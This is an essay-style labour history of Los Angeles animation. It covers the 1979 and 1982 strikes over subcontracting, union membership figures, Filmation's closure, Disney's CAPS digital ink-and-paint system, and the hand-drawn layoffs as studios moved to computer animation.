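Residuals would have been worth a great deal. Hanna-Barbera still earned most of its income from old series in 1985, and an MGM official once told Barbera that *Tom and Jerry* reruns had brought in $26 million in one year. Nearly two decades after the failed drive, cartoon writers still had no residuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Cartoon Writers Hope to Ink Union Contract* (1988) reports that studios typically paid them $3,000 to $6,000 for a half-hour script. Members of the Writers Guild, which represented live-action television writers, received at least $12,176 for a half-hour network show, plus residuals.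 Cartoon writing had stayed in Los Angeles, but this had not given the writers much bargaining power.

### The strike that won in 1979

The union had also raised subcontracting in the 1969 talks, but set it aside to concentrate on residuals. By 1978, three-quarters of Hanna-Barbera's production work took place outside its own studio. The union's new leaders, Hester and president Moe Gollub, a layout artist, demanded a "runaway clause" that would bar studios from subcontracting work outside Los Angeles County unless too few qualified people were available there.

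Hanna-Barbera and several other television studios refused the clause, and the union local began its first strike on 7 August 1979. The networks expected new Saturday-morning cartoons in September, and a studio that missed the date could lose its contract. The studios accepted the clause within about two weeks. Disney was not involved because it did not yet send animation work overseas.

The union immediately enforced the clause it had won, fining the Ruby-Spears studio $50,000 for a breach within a week. But the clause made an exception for shortages of qualified people, and several studios helped create such a shortage by cutting their local staff. Hanna-Barbera also ended the visas of many Canadian artists, then told them the union was to blame.

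By 1982, Hanna-Barbera was sending about two-thirds of its animation work to South Korea and Taiwan. The 1978 figure of three-quarters covered all work done outside the studio, so the two are not directly comparable, but they do not suggest that much work returned to Los Angeles. The strike won the union a contract term and may have slowed the move abroad a little, but it did not stop it.

### The strike that lost in 1982

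The clause expired with the contract in the summer of 1982. The union wanted to strengthen it, the television studios wanted to remove it, and Disney, which had begun sending work overseas, refused to accept it. The local then had about 1,600 members and contracts with 45 studios.

*Mouse in Transition*, by Steve Hulett, describes in detail what followed and is frank about the union's mistakes. Hulett was a Disney story writer who had never been to a union meeting before that year, and he later became the union's business representative. At the meeting on the strike vote, a storyboard artist warned that the studios were ready this time, and Gollub replied, "Not true." Gollub also assured members that the parent union, IATSE, supported a strike and that they would vote again before walking out. About two-thirds of the few hundred people present voted yes. There was no further vote, and IATSE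 never gave its support.

The strike began on 5 August. Members had no strike fund and could not claim unemployment benefit, though the union offered some interest-free loans. Other IATSE locals kept working because IATSE was due to negotiate with the big studios in November. Some television artists secretly drew storyboards at home, and messengers took them to the studios. Hulett lived on salads and lost so much weight that people thought he was ill.

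At Disney, artists could not take work home because the company kept all the drawings inside the studio. Lawyers told some of them they could resign from the union and cross the picket line without penalty. The union's own lawyer confirmed this at a packed meeting, and resignation letters started arriving the next day. IATSE's president then ordered Hester and Gollub to end the strike and get whatever deal they could. Hulett counts 96 Disney artists, about half the staff, who resigned and went back to work two days before the union announced the end of the strike. The strike had lasted ten weeks, and the new contract contained no real protection against subcontracting.

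### Why the same demand failed the second time

The biggest change since 1979 was that the studios could now manage without their Los Angeles staff. After the first strike, they built up a stock of cartoons at their foreign studios, according to *The Animation Guild Strikes!*, which draws on a union history by the animator Tom Sito. The August 1979 walkout had threatened the autumn season, but many shows stayed on schedule despite the August 1982 walkout. The union was trying to stop the growth of foreign production when it could already supply the networks during a strike.

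The union's lack of money and its quarrel with IATSE also affected how the strike ended. With an adequate strike fund, members might have held out through the winter and obtained better terms. It is less likely that they would have saved the clause, because the foreign studios could have kept delivering episodes, and every extra week would have given American producers another reason to rely on them.

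This explanation does not fully account for Disney, which also held out even though it had no stock of foreign-made features to release and work on its drawings had stopped. Disney released a feature only every two or three years, so it had no deadline and a ten-week delay did it little harm, while the artists lost ten weeks' pay. The television studios had been vulnerable in 1979 because they faced a deadline and had nothing else to deliver, but in 1982 they had other material to deliver.

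Widening the strike probably weakened it. The union hoped that stopping the whole industry would put more pressure on the studios that subcontracted most. But it also called out Disney's artists, who had less power to hurt their employer, and picketed Filmation, which did nearly all its work in the United States. Filmation's head, Lou Scheimer, joined the picket line outside his studio.

### The fall in membership

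Local 839, the Animation Guild, had a record 2,079 members in 1979 and 866 active members after the 1982 strike. The Guild's history puts the figure at 800 in 1987. Hulett recalled in the Guild's magazine that active membership was just over 700 at the end of the 1980s.

The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1988 that the local had 1,000 members and had lost more than half its membership in the previous five years. The 1,000 may include inactive members. But the five-year period must be wrong if the local had already fallen to 866 active members after the strike. A loss of more than half is about right if measured from the 1979 peak.

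The union lost about 480 members between 1979 and the start of the second strike, while the runaway clause was in force. This is further evidence that the clause protected few jobs. The bigger fall around the strike is harder to interpret as job loss, because some of the people who left the union kept their jobs, including the 96 Disney artists who resigned from it so that they could go back to work.

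Some jobs in Los Angeles were also outside the union. By 1988, the busiest cartoon producer was DIC Enterprises in Burbank, a non-union company that hired nearly all its writers as freelancers. Local 839 tried and failed to organise DIC's workers in 1984 and 1988. The fall from 2,079 to 800 therefore overstates the loss of animation jobs in the city, though nobody involved doubted that the loss was large. Hester described the 1988 contract talks as an attempt to survive "by seeing how little we can give up".

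### When and why Filmation closed

Filmation, the last television studio doing all its work in the United States, closed in early February 1989, although The Animation Guild's history gives the year as 1988. Hulett, who was writing scripts there at the time, recalls in The Animation Guild's *Filmation's Last Days* (2016) that the company thought it had found a buyer in late 1988. On a Thursday in the last week of January 1989, Scheimer told the staff that layoffs would take place "a week from Friday". If that Thursday was 26 January, the layoffs fell on 3 February, the date usually given for the closure.

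Newspapers from the time date Filmation's closure to 1989. In May of that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Marvel Productions Plans Move to West Los Angeles* said that Filmation had closed "earlier this year". The Guild's date of 1988 probably comes from the search for a buyer, which began before the closure.

The exact day mattered legally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Under New Law, Baxter Discloses Layoffs of 120 at Its Irvine Subsidiary*, a federal law took effect on 4 February 1989 that required employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs and closures. Hulett doesn't mention the law, so the timing may have been a coincidence, but it was convenient for the owners. Scheimer said he had at least secured the studio's veterans a week's pay for each year of service.

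Foreign competition was one of several reasons for the closure. In the mid-1980s Filmation had been the biggest animation studio in Los Angeles, larger than Hanna-Barbera or Disney. *American animators finding foreign competition hard to fight* (Perisco, 1987) reports that Filmation went from 650 employees to 250 in one year. Scheimer, who had long resisted subcontracting, now expected to send some of the ink-and-paint work for future features to Asia. He said he had looked for a way to avoid it, but "[I] just don't have the answer".

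A half-hour episode of Filmation's last series, *Bugzburg*, cost more than $250,000, while some producers using Asian studios spent less than $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artists Fearing Fate of 2 New Cartoons*. Over the 65 episodes Filmation planned, the difference comes to more than $3 million. But the studio had also lost money on a *Pinocchio* film that cost about $10 million and took $2.7 million at the box office, and television stations were being offered more cartoons than they wanted, a problem that cheaper drawing would not have solved.

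Filmation's buyers, a European group backed by the cosmetics company L'Oréal, seem to have wanted the studio's old programmes more than its staff. *Bugzburg* was unfinished when Filmation shut, and former executives said the new owners were looking for a studio in the Far East to complete it.

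## Rising output after digital ink and paint

The Los Angeles animation union had only about 750 members ten months after Filmation closed, but by 1994 it had around 3,000, more than ever before. Between those dates, Disney stopped painting cels and began colouring its films on computers. One of the trade's largest occupations was disappearing while studios competed for anyone who could animate. Lower costs explain little of this hiring, so it was mostly not an output effect, in which cheaper production creates jobs. Few of the new jobs suited people who had painted cels.

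### From paper to film without a cel

Disney hired Pixar in 1986 to help build the Computer Animation Production System (CAPS). Disney used the system for one shot near the end of *The Little Mermaid* (1989), then for all of *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990). It kept CAPS secret for years because it feared that audiences would think less of films that involved computers. The fullest description comes from Barbara Robertson, the first journalist Disney allowed to see the system. Her July 1994 article for Computer Graphics World survives in a newsgroup post by Ong (1995), *Some info on Disney's CAPS system*.

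Animators still drew in pencil, but the steps after drawing changed. For the three-second shot of the girl and the cat, a scene planner would make rough scans of the 72 drawings and fill in a digital exposure sheet, a table that lists the drawings in each frame and the camera's movements. A checker would play the pencil version on a screen and look for mistakes, such as a shadow that stays behind after the cat has gone. An operator would then scan the drawings again at full resolution. After other artists had chosen the colours, a painter would select the assigned red for the girl's coat and fill inside its outline. The computers would then combine the girl, the cat and the background, add any blur or dust, and send the frames to a machine that recorded them on film.

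| Task | With cels | With CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the lines off the paper | Xerox crew copies them onto cels | Operators scan them |
| Choosing colours | About nine palettes for a typical film | Up to one palette per scene |
| Colouring | Painters use paint and brushes | Painters use a screen |
| Combining layers | Camera operators photograph a stack | Software does it automatically |
| Final check | Checkers flip through cels by hand | Checkers watch the scene on a screen |

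CAPS was still a production line, with a quota for every department. Up to six painters could work on the same scene at once, and together they finished at least 300 feet of film a week, or three minutes and twenty seconds. At that rate, an 80-minute feature would take 24 weeks.

The system also brought back some of the work that the Xerox camera had eliminated. The supervisor of Ink and Paint said that before CAPS, Disney could afford coloured outlines only for the most important characters. By 1994 some characters had ten or twelve line colours, about as many as the most elaborate hand-inked characters. Painters also began blending colours to give characters rosy cheeks and rounder noses, which the department's manager called "an extra step, but it's worth it". Painters therefore spent some of the time they saved on each drawing doing more work on it.

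### Painters and camera operators at Disney

No count of Disney's painters or camera operators before and after CAPS seems to survive, so the number who lost their jobs is unknown. An early Pixar plan gives a rough idea of the crew size its engineers had in mind. The DIX Project's *The Caps Project* reports that the plan proposed eleven kinds of workstation with five to ten copies of each, or 55 to 110 machines in total. Ink and Paint alone had employed more than 200 people in 1954. But Disney may have bought more machines than Pixar proposed or run them in shifts, and the department had probably shrunk before CAPS arrived.

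Some people made the switch. Robertson met Carmen Sanderson, who had joined Disney straight from high school in 1945 and was painting on a computer nearly 49 years later. Ann Tucker, the head of scene planning, had worked on Disney films before CAPS, and the final checker, Teri MacDonald, had once sorted and flipped through the cels by hand. Robertson could not have met anyone who had already left, and she doesn't mention any former camera operators. Scanning and scene planning would have been sensible jobs for them because both involve camera positions, but it is unclear whether any of them moved there.

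Disney's painters were probably better placed than the inkers had been in 1960. They no longer needed a steady hand with a brush, but their eye for colour was still useful, and the studio was now making more films instead of fewer.

Some of the painters CAPS replaced had never worked in California. An Associated Press article in the student newspaper The Daily Tar Heel (1989) reports that workers in China did some of the inking and painting for *The Little Mermaid*. They presumably lost that business when Disney moved to CAPS, so the computers may have brought some colouring back to Los Angeles. Something similar had happened after Disney's *Tron* (1982). Bill Kroyer, an animator on the film, recalled in a talk (Kroyer, 1996) that its credits list a couple of hundred artists who painted mattes (masks for combining images) in Taiwan. He said computers could do all of that work a year later.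 Union figures from Los Angeles would not show the losses in China or Taiwan.

Hand painting survived as a way of making collectors' items. The Los Angeles Times (1992) cites an estimate that the North American market for animation art was worth up to $100 million a year. Films made with CAPS produced no cels to sell, so Disney had artists paint some specially for galleries. This work employed very few people. Cartoon Brew's *Disney's Quartet Of Remaining Ink And Paint Artists* describes a department that eventually had four members.

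### Hanna-Barbera's earlier system

Hanna-Barbera had adopted similar technology several years before Disney. Marc Levoy developed it as a student at Cornell University in the 1970s and describes its history on Stanford's *1976 Charles Goodwin Sands Memorial Medal* page. Artists could draw on the computer or scan drawings from paper. They then filled enclosed areas with colour, much as Photoshop's paint-bucket tool does, and merged the characters with a background. They could also move each layer separately to create an impression of depth.

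Levoy and his adviser first offered the system to Disney, where veteran animators wanted nothing to do with it. Hanna-Barbera was more receptive because labour costs had brought it close to ending production in the United States, and it hoped computers would let it keep some work there. Levoy writes that the union did not believe this and disliked the idea of computers, "leading to a bitter strike in 1982". This overstates his invention's role in the strike, which was mainly about subcontracting.

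Hanna-Barbera used the system until 1996. At its peak in the late 1980s, the system handled a third of the studio's yearly domestic production, including episodes of *The Flintstones* and *Scooby-Doo*. But by then the studio had sent most of its work abroad, so subcontracting probably eliminated more of its painters' jobs than the computers did. No count of its painters or camera staff seems to survive, and Levoy says only that the animators learned to use the system.

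The system probably saved money. Wallace (1981), a paper by another of its developers, reports that it and similar systems had cut costs compared with traditional methods. But the savings were not enough to compete with Asian wages. Levoy writes that American labour eventually became too expensive even with the computers, and Hanna-Barbera sold the system to a company in Taiwan. Computers may have delayed the loss of jobs in Los Angeles, but they did not create a boom there. One person who did well, Ann Tucker, had been the system's most expert user at Hanna-Barbera before she moved to Disney.

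### The size of the boom

The Animation Guild puts Disney's animation staff at 125 in 1985 and 1,500 by 1995. The 1995 figure probably includes people outside California. The Los Angeles Times' *New Animation Boom Creates Hot Demand for Artists* (September 1994) reported 700 employees at Disney's Burbank unit, and the company also had animators in Florida and Paris. Even 700 would be more than five times the 1985 total.

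Union membership in Los Angeles grew as sharply, from 715 in 1987 to 3,000 in 1994, according to the animator and union official Tom Sito in *Late Great 2D Animation Renaissance Part 1*. Steve Hulett of the union told the Associated Press in 1989 that it had 2,800 members a decade earlier. The 1994 total is higher than that figure and other counts for 1979, which are much lower.

Not all of the growth came from new jobs. In February 1996, the union's newsletter, The Peg-Board (1996), reported that artists had refused to work on a new HBO series until the producer signed a union contract. It also reported dozens of calls from artists who were leaving non-union studios for union ones. Such moves add union members without adding jobs, so if they were also happening before 1994, membership growth overstates hiring.

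Pay is better evidence that employers were short of people. Sito recalls that salaries tripled and studios offered signing bonuses, though pay fell again after the boom. Year-round jobs replaced the seasonal work that had been normal in television.

### Did cheaper production cause it?

The timing seems to favour CAPS over hit films as the cause of the growth in union membership. Membership was still low more than a year after the hit *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* (1988), then quadrupled in the five years after Disney adopted CAPS. But *Roger Rabbit* is a poor test of whether a hit could raise membership in Los Angeles, because a crew in England did most of the animation.

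Film budgets are harder to reconcile with the idea that lower costs caused the boom. The main purpose of CAPS was to reduce costs, and Den of Geek's *The Rescuers Down Under* reports that Disney spent $10 million on it. *The Arrival of Computer Animation* (2015) repeats an unattributed estimate that CAPS saved about $6 million on *The Lion King* (1994) alone. However, Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital* quotes a Disney member of the CAPS team who said the films "cost about as much to make as they did before CAPS came online". Artists had thought of new things to do with the tools.

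The claims that CAPS, Disney's digital ink-and-paint system, saved money and that it did not could both be true. *The Little Mermaid* has three multiplane shots, in which layers of artwork move separately to create depth, because Disney could not afford more. *The Lion King*, made with CAPS, has hundreds. CAPS made *The Lion King* far less expensive than it would have been by hand, but did not make it less expensive than *The Little Mermaid*, because Disney spent most of the savings on richer pictures.

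Disney also made films more often, but it had decided to do so for reasons other than digital ink and paint. Michael Eisner and Jeffrey Katzenberg, the executives who took over in 1984, wanted a new animated film every year instead of every three years, at about $10 million each. *The Little Mermaid* cost about twice that, and Disney kept expanding anyway, which suggests the plan did not depend on low costs.

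CAPS did make the faster schedule easier to keep. Peter Schneider, president of Disney's feature animation division, told Robertson that the studio could not have made its recent films by hand at the same speed and quality. Schneider had reason to praise the system because he had pushed for it, but the number of multiplane shots supports his claim.

Growing revenue explains the expansion better than savings do. Disney released *Bambi* (1942) on video in the autumn of 1989 and sold 10.5 million cassettes in about two months. At the asking price of $26.99, buyers would have spent $283 million, which showed that a successful cartoon could keep earning for decades. *Oliver & Company* (1988) had just taken $53 million, a record for an animated film's first release. Shops and cinemas kept part of these sums, but the saving of $6 million per film was still small by comparison.

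Studios do not always spend income from old films on new ones, as MGM's reliance on reissues had shown. Disney's managers invested in new films because the characters could also sell toys and bring visitors to the theme parks. Katzenberg said that animation's value to the company went "way beyond the specific profits" of a film. Sito says *The Lion King* generated more than $2 billion worldwide.

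Other studios wanted a share of Disney's success. In 1994, Fox announced that it would spend $100 million on a studio in Arizona with 300 employees. Steven Spielberg's company Amblin planned a staff of about 300 in Burbank, with only about 50 moving from its London studio. Warner Bros. and Turner were hiring too. The Spokesman-Review reported in April 1997 that competition between Warner and the new studio DreamWorks had caused a hiring frenzy a year or two earlier. This competition pushed up wages and added jobs, but Disney's hits had attracted most of the competitors.

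Television added work as well. Animation World Network's *Late Great 2D Animation Renaissance Part 2* describes how *The Simpsons* and new channels such as MTV and Nickelodeon created a market for cartoons aimed at adults and older children. But a television series created fewer jobs in Los Angeles than might be expected from its length, because studios still sent much of the drawing abroad. Disney also did the writing and planning for its video sequels in Los Angeles and most of the production overseas. The membership totals do not separate television from features, so it is uncertain how much television contributed.

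The strongest argument that CAPS helped cause the boom is that it made the films look better and so helped produce the hits. The Los Angeles Times attributed the demand for artists to both computer technology and Disney's success, but called the success the main reason studios were investing in big-screen cartoons. *Roger Rabbit* and *The Little Mermaid* succeeded with painted cels, so a studio did not need CAPS to have a hit. CAPS did not guarantee a hit either, since *The Rescuers Down Under*, the first film made entirely with it, did poorly in cinemas. *Beauty and the Beast* and *The Lion King* would have looked plainer without CAPS and might have earned less, but nobody can say how much less.

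Hanna-Barbera is the closest comparison to Disney. It had similar tools and also wanted to save money, yet its domestic production declined. The comparison is loose because television and features were different businesses, but it suggests that better tools add jobs only where demand grows faster than the labour needed for each film falls. At Disney, hit films and video sales supplied that demand.

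### Who got the new jobs

Many of the new jobs went to people just out of art school. In 1994, Disney, Warner and *The Simpsons* all left messages for Ricky Nierva, aged 22, who took a job at Turner for $950 a week. His classmate Eric Koenig had five offers and began animating at once, in a position he said would have taken "five to seven years to get into" twenty years earlier. Studios wanted graduates partly because Disney already had many of the best-known animators under contract.

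Studios also recruited abroad. The Independent's *You just can't get the staff* reports that Disney advertised in the British press for hand-drawn and computer animators. By August 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drawing on Talent Overseas*, Disney had about 300 people in Paris and Warner had more than 100 artists in London. The Guild describes the hiring of foreign artists in Los Angeles as runaway production in reverse. Studios would probably not have recruited so widely if former cel painters could have filled the same jobs. Painting had not taught them to draw movement, and few employers in a hurry would have spent years teaching them when art schools were producing graduates who already knew how.

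Computer jobs may not have been much easier for cel painters to get. *Multimedia and digital visual effects* (Scott 1998) reports a 1996 survey of members of two professional groups in southern California. The typical respondent was in their late thirties, and about three-quarters had been born outside the region. Women made up 40 per cent of respondents in one group and 29 per cent in the more technical one, whereas cel painting had been mostly women's work. The survey gives no sign that the new industry was hiring large numbers of former painters, but it is weak evidence because Scott did not ask about past painting jobs, fewer than three in ten members replied, and only about 9 per cent of respondents worked in animation.

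In 1969, painters and inkers outnumbered animators in the Los Angeles union, according to Animation World Network's *The Great Alliance Report*. Most of their jobs had gone abroad before CAPS existed, and the boom of the 1990s did not bring them back. In the 1980s, Kroyer had seen artists watch a computer-driven drawing machine and fear for their careers. He told a conference in July 1995 that all his friends were working. But Kroyer was an animator and director, and a retired cel painter might have described her friends' situation differently.

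## Skill obsolescence in the move to computer animation

Four months after Kroyer said that all his friends were working, Disney released Pixar's *Toy Story*. Its success did not hurt Disney's hand-drawn staff at first, and the company's animation workforce kept growing, reaching 2,200 in 1999. The Advocate's *Walt Disney lays off 250 animation employees* (2002) attributes that figure to Thomas Schumacher, the division's president. By January 2004 only 600 employees remained, all in Burbank.

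The usual explanation, that computers made drawing skills obsolete, is more convincing for clean-up artists than for animators. *Shutting Down the Studio (2000–2004)* (2022), a book chapter about Disney's Florida studio, attributes the end of the hand-drawn boom to computer-generated imagery. This fits what happened to clean-up artists, whose job had no real equivalent in computer animation. It fits animators less well because Disney was paying them far more than it had a few years earlier to make films that earned far less.

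### The cuts at Disney

In April 2001, Disney executives told department heads in Burbank that feature animation cost too much. After finishing *Treasure Planet*, the studio would return to making one hand-drawn feature at a time, and everyone would take a pay cut of 30 to 50 per cent when their contract expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation*. Disney as a whole was cutting 4,000 jobs.

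Kim reported the union's figures for three departments in *Disney layoffs might hit city*. Disney planned to cut 33 of its 127 clean-up artists, 23 of its 41 layout artists and 47 per cent of its 71 traditional animators, leaving "about 34" animators. The 34 is probably a slip, because a 47 per cent cut would leave 38, the number in the Los Angeles Times.

Disney laid off about 200 people in Burbank that year. It then closed the Secret Lab, its digital effects unit, eliminating about 300 more jobs.

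In March 2002, Schumacher announced up to 265 further cuts in Burbank, which would reduce the staff from 1,300 to about 1,000 by May 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts*. Clean-up fared worst, with the department due to shrink from more than 90 paid positions to six, according to Orlando Weekly's *Animated hijinks*, a column hostile to Schumacher. The starting number agrees with the union's, since 127 less 33 leaves 94. Six was probably the number of permanent posts, because six people could hardly have cleaned up a whole feature and Burbank still had *Home on the Range* (2004) to finish.

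Cuts at Disney's other studios followed in 2003. Screen Daily reported that Disney laid off all 89 employees at its studio outside Paris in June after finding no satisfactory buyer. It also dismissed 50 people in Orlando, and in September it confirmed that it would close its Tokyo studio, which employed 103 artists (Mays, 2003, *Disney disbands Japanese studio*). About 30 of the Tokyo staff were to transfer elsewhere in the company, according to a Japanese newspaper report reposted as *Disney closes Tokyo animation dept*.

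Disney's Florida studio was the last to close, on 12 January 2004. Disney had moved it into a new $70 million building in 1998 but cancelled its next film in November 2003. *Disney animation studio in Orlando, Fla., is closing* (Associated Press) puts the loss at about 258 jobs. Disney said it would offer some of these people work in Burbank. *Disney Closes Florida Animation Studio* (Drees, 2004) cites reports of between two and 20 such transfers.

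### Adding up the losses

Published staff totals for these years are easy to misread because some cover only Burbank and others include contractors or the other studios. In March 2002, the Los Angeles Times counted 1,300 staff in Burbank, while Macdonald's *Disney Cuts Jobs* gave 1,500 employees and contractors for the whole operation.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Disney animation shed 500 jobs in 2001. Animation World Network's *Disney Feature Animation Cuts More Than 250 Jobs* (2002) shows that this total includes the Secret Lab, with about 200 jobs lost in Burbank and 300 at the lab, so adding the lab's losses to it would count them twice. Orlando Weekly reported that Feature Animation's staff fell from 1,846 to 1,368, a similar loss of 478.

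The table uses that count for 2001 and the announced number for each later cut.

| Period | Cut | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to mid-2001 | Fall from 2,200 to 1,846 | 354 |
| 2001 | Burbank layoffs and the Secret Lab | 478 |
| 2002 to 2003 | Burbank | up to 265 |
| 2003 | Paris | 89 |
| 2003 | Orlando layoffs | 50 |
| 2003 to 2004 | Tokyo | 103 |
| January 2004 | Florida closure | 258 |
| | **Total** | **1,597** |

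Staff numbers fell by 1,600, from 2,200 to 600, and the announced cuts account for most of that decline. The close match between the cuts and the decline is partly luck, because the 265 was a maximum, some people transferred, and the Tokyo studio worked for a different Disney division, so its staff may not have been included in the 2,200. The table also suggests that more than 350 jobs had gone before the 2001 restructuring. The decline may have started even earlier, since a wire report reposted as *Disney Shuts Florida Animation Studio Unit* dates the peak to late 1997.

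Net figures understate how many people left. Hulett, of the union, wrote in a comment on The Animation Guild's *Animation Employment, Fall 2009* (2009) that Disney Feature Animation had more than 1,400 staff in 1995 and that 90 per cent of them were gone by 2004. That would leave about 140 people from 1995 among the 600 remaining staff, so Disney must have hired most of the 600 after *Toy Story*. Hulett's percentage looks like a rough estimate, and some of those who left went to better jobs at other studios.

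### Did the films need different skills?

Schumacher said in 2002 that films due in 2006 and 2007 would require skills "different than the skill set of the core staff now". Disney set aside $1 million to retrain traditional artists, or about $1,000 for each person due to remain in Burbank.

In 2001 Disney planned to cut 56 per cent of its layout artists, 46 per cent of its animators and 26 per cent of its clean-up artists. These cuts seem to fit a plan to make fewer drawn films better than they fit skill obsolescence. If obsolete skills were the main reason, clean-up should have lost the largest share of its staff, because it had no counterpart in CG. Layout artists finish their part of a film well before clean-up artists do, so they run out of work first when no other film is coming.

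The 2002 plan fits Schumacher's explanation much better, because it removed nearly the whole clean-up department. Kevin Koch, the union's president, said in Animation Magazine's *2D Animation Dead, Dying or Just Napping* (2003) that many animators were making the change successfully. But he said the nearest CG job to clean-up was "finaling", fixing places where parts of digital models collide, which was so technical that learning it was almost like starting again. Digital ink and paint was "a completely lost job category" for anyone who could not move into compositing. The software that replaced cel painting had lasted little more than a decade at Disney.

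CG crews were smaller, so some people lost jobs that retraining alone could not have saved. Ann Daly, head of feature animation at DreamWorks, said a CG film needed about 100 fewer people than one combining drawn and computer animation, and that the studio had let about that many go. She said most of its animators had a chance to learn CG, but there were not enough positions for everyone.

Disney also gave reasons for its closures that did not depend on the artists' skills. It closed Paris to concentrate production in the United States, and said it could no longer support the extra capacity in Tokyo. David Stainton, who had succeeded Schumacher, said of the Florida closure that it would help to have everyone "under one roof", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Shuts Animation Studio in Florida*.

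### High pay and weak films

The bidding war of the 1990s had made Disney's animators very expensive. Sito, then president of the union local, told the Los Angeles Times that an experienced animator's pay had risen from $1,500 a week to nearly $3,000. Some made $5,000 a week, and a few stars earned about $1 million a year. A 50 per cent cut would return an animator making $3,000 a week to the pay level at the start of the boom. By 2001 Disney had little competition for animators, since Fox had shut its animation unit and Warner had shrunk its own, according to Orlando Weekly's *Time for a toon up*.

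Disney's hand-drawn films were meanwhile earning less. Drees reports that *The Lion King* cost around $45 million to make and took about $313 million in American cinemas. *Tarzan* (1999) was a success but cost more than $150 million. *The Emperor's New Groove* (2000) took $89 million and *Atlantis* (2001) $84 million, and Disney told staff it could no longer make a profit on a film that grossed $100 million. A studio in that position would have needed to cut pay or staff even without CG.

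Some drawn films still did well. In 2002 Disney released two mainly hand-drawn films: *Lilo & Stitch*, which cost about $80 million and took $263 million worldwide, and *Treasure Planet*, which cost $140 million and flopped. Audiences therefore cannot have been rejecting drawing itself. *The Tigger Movie* (2000), which the Tokyo studio had worked on, cost $6.5 million and brought in about $153 million from cinemas and video.

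Disney closed its Florida studio, which made *Lilo & Stitch*, and its Tokyo studio, which made *The Tigger Movie*, but it kept making drawn films for a time. It was having *Jungle Book 2* animated in Australia. Animation Magazine's *Pencils Down at Walt Disney Animation Japan* (2003) reports that Tokyo's work would go to studios there and in the United States. Less than a week before the Florida closure, Disney's chairman, Michael Eisner, told investors that its cheaply made video sequels should earn more than $1 billion in profit over their lifetime. For a few years, then, some of the demand for drawing moved to cheaper artists, much as it had in television. Canemaker's *Pen succumbs to power of pixel* reports that in 2005 Disney announced it would close the Australian studio, its last for hand-drawn animation.

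Disney still had a good box-office reason to switch to computer animation (CG). *Shrek* and *Monsters, Inc.* were big hits in 2001, and *Ice Age* took $48 million on its opening weekend in March 2002, just before Schumacher announced his second round of cuts. An executive could think a good drawn film might succeed but that CG was a safer use of $100 million. If most studios thought so, drawing skills would lose their market whether or not audiences were tired of drawn films. Disney could also cut its own staff without releasing fewer films, because it distributed Pixar's.

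Disney sometimes let go more animators than it could spare. When its theme-park designers wanted new animation of Stitch for a ride, so few of the animators from *Lilo & Stitch* remained at Feature Animation that it could not match their style. Drees writes that the designers had to hire an independent studio, Renegade Animation.

### The closure of the Secret Lab

Disney created the Secret Lab in 1999 by merging Dream Quest Images, an effects company it owned, with Feature Animation's computer graphics unit, according to Widescreen Review's *Disney's The Secret Lab* (1999). Disney announced the lab's closure only months before Schumacher said the core staff had the wrong skills. Closing a digital effects and graphics unit was an odd choice if Disney's problem was a shortage of digital skills.

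Lyons writes in *A Real Throwback* that the lab's one full-length animated feature, *Dinosaur* (2000), earned less than Disney had hoped, and that the studio cancelled the second, *Wildlife*. Schumacher said the lab was no longer looking for outside contracts and that he did not need a separate company to produce effects for Disney films. Animation World Network's *Disney's Secret Lab Closes Its Doors* puts the planned layoffs at about 350, above the later figure of 300.

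Schumacher's explanation may still be true. Creating smoke or an explosion for a live-action film is a different skill from making a character act, and Disney may have kept the people best suited to its CG features. But the closure shows that computer skills gave workers little protection when a film disappointed or the company changed its plans. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Closes Unit Devoted to Pixar Sequels* reported that Disney closed another CG unit in 2006, after it agreed to buy Pixar and no longer needed its own team to make Pixar sequels. In 2010, Disney decided to close a 450-person digital studio it ran with the director Robert Zemeckis (Eller and Chmielewski, 2010).

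### What happened to animators' pay

Pay is a more direct test of skill obsolescence than layoffs. The Animation Guild's *A Decade of Animator Wages* (2009) gives median weekly pay from the union's surveys. The table shows selected years, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Hand-drawn animators | CG animators |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $2,057 | $1,850 |
| 2001 | $2,200 | $1,882 |
| 2003 | $1,963 | $2,000 |
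| 2005 | $1,785 | $2,011 |
| 2006 | $1,425 | $1,809 |
| 2007 | $1,530 | $1,672 |
| 2008 | $2,080 | $1,745 |

Between 2001 and 2006, median pay fell by 35 per cent for hand-drawn animators and by 4 per cent for CG animators. This is good evidence that drawing lost value, because a general slump in animation should have hurt both groups. The end of the bidding war does not fully explain the fall, since the 2006 median for hand-drawn animators was below even the $1,500 a week that Sito gave as the rate before the boom, despite more than a decade of inflation.

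Then hand-drawn pay rose by 36 per cent in one year and overtook CG pay. The Guild attributes the jump to more hiring of traditional animators. Disney had bought Pixar and put Pixar's leaders in charge of its animation, and it was making a hand-drawn feature again, *The Princess and the Frog* (2009). Drawing skills still had market value in 2006, but pay for them had come to depend heavily on demand from a very small number of studios.

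The surveys are too rough to support much more than that. Only 18 to 23 per cent of members returned the forms, and the earlier "character animator" category included a few people who did not work in pencil. So few hand-drawn animators were left by 2008 that the median could have moved a lot if one studio hired well-paid veterans. Animators who had left the trade presumably did not fill in the forms, so the medians probably understate how much hand-drawn animators as a group lost from the change.

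### The recovery to 2013

The union local had about 3,000 members in 1994. Kim put the number at about 2,000 in April 2001, before Disney had carried out its layoffs. If both figures are right, membership had fallen by about a third before the restructuring began. But Kim described the 2,000 as people working for four big studios, so total membership may have been higher. In 2006 the parent union, IATSE, still gave the membership only as more than 2,000.

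Growth at other studios then began to make up for cuts at Disney. When Disney laid off more feature staff in March 2007, hiring at DreamWorks and Sony soon offset the loss, according to The Animation Guild's *Employment ups and downs* (2007). The Guild's *2013* (2014) reports that the number of people working under its contracts rose from 2,376 in late 2008 to 2,698 in late 2010 and 2,924 in late 2013, which the Guild called an all-time high.

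Animation Magazine's *L.A. Animation Jobs Hit All Time High* reports a higher figure from Guild data, with more than 3,350 people employed in 2013. The most likely reason for the gap is that this figure counts everyone who worked at some point in the year, while 2,924 is the number at work in one quarter. Because so many people moved between projects, the annual total would be well above the number employed at any one time.

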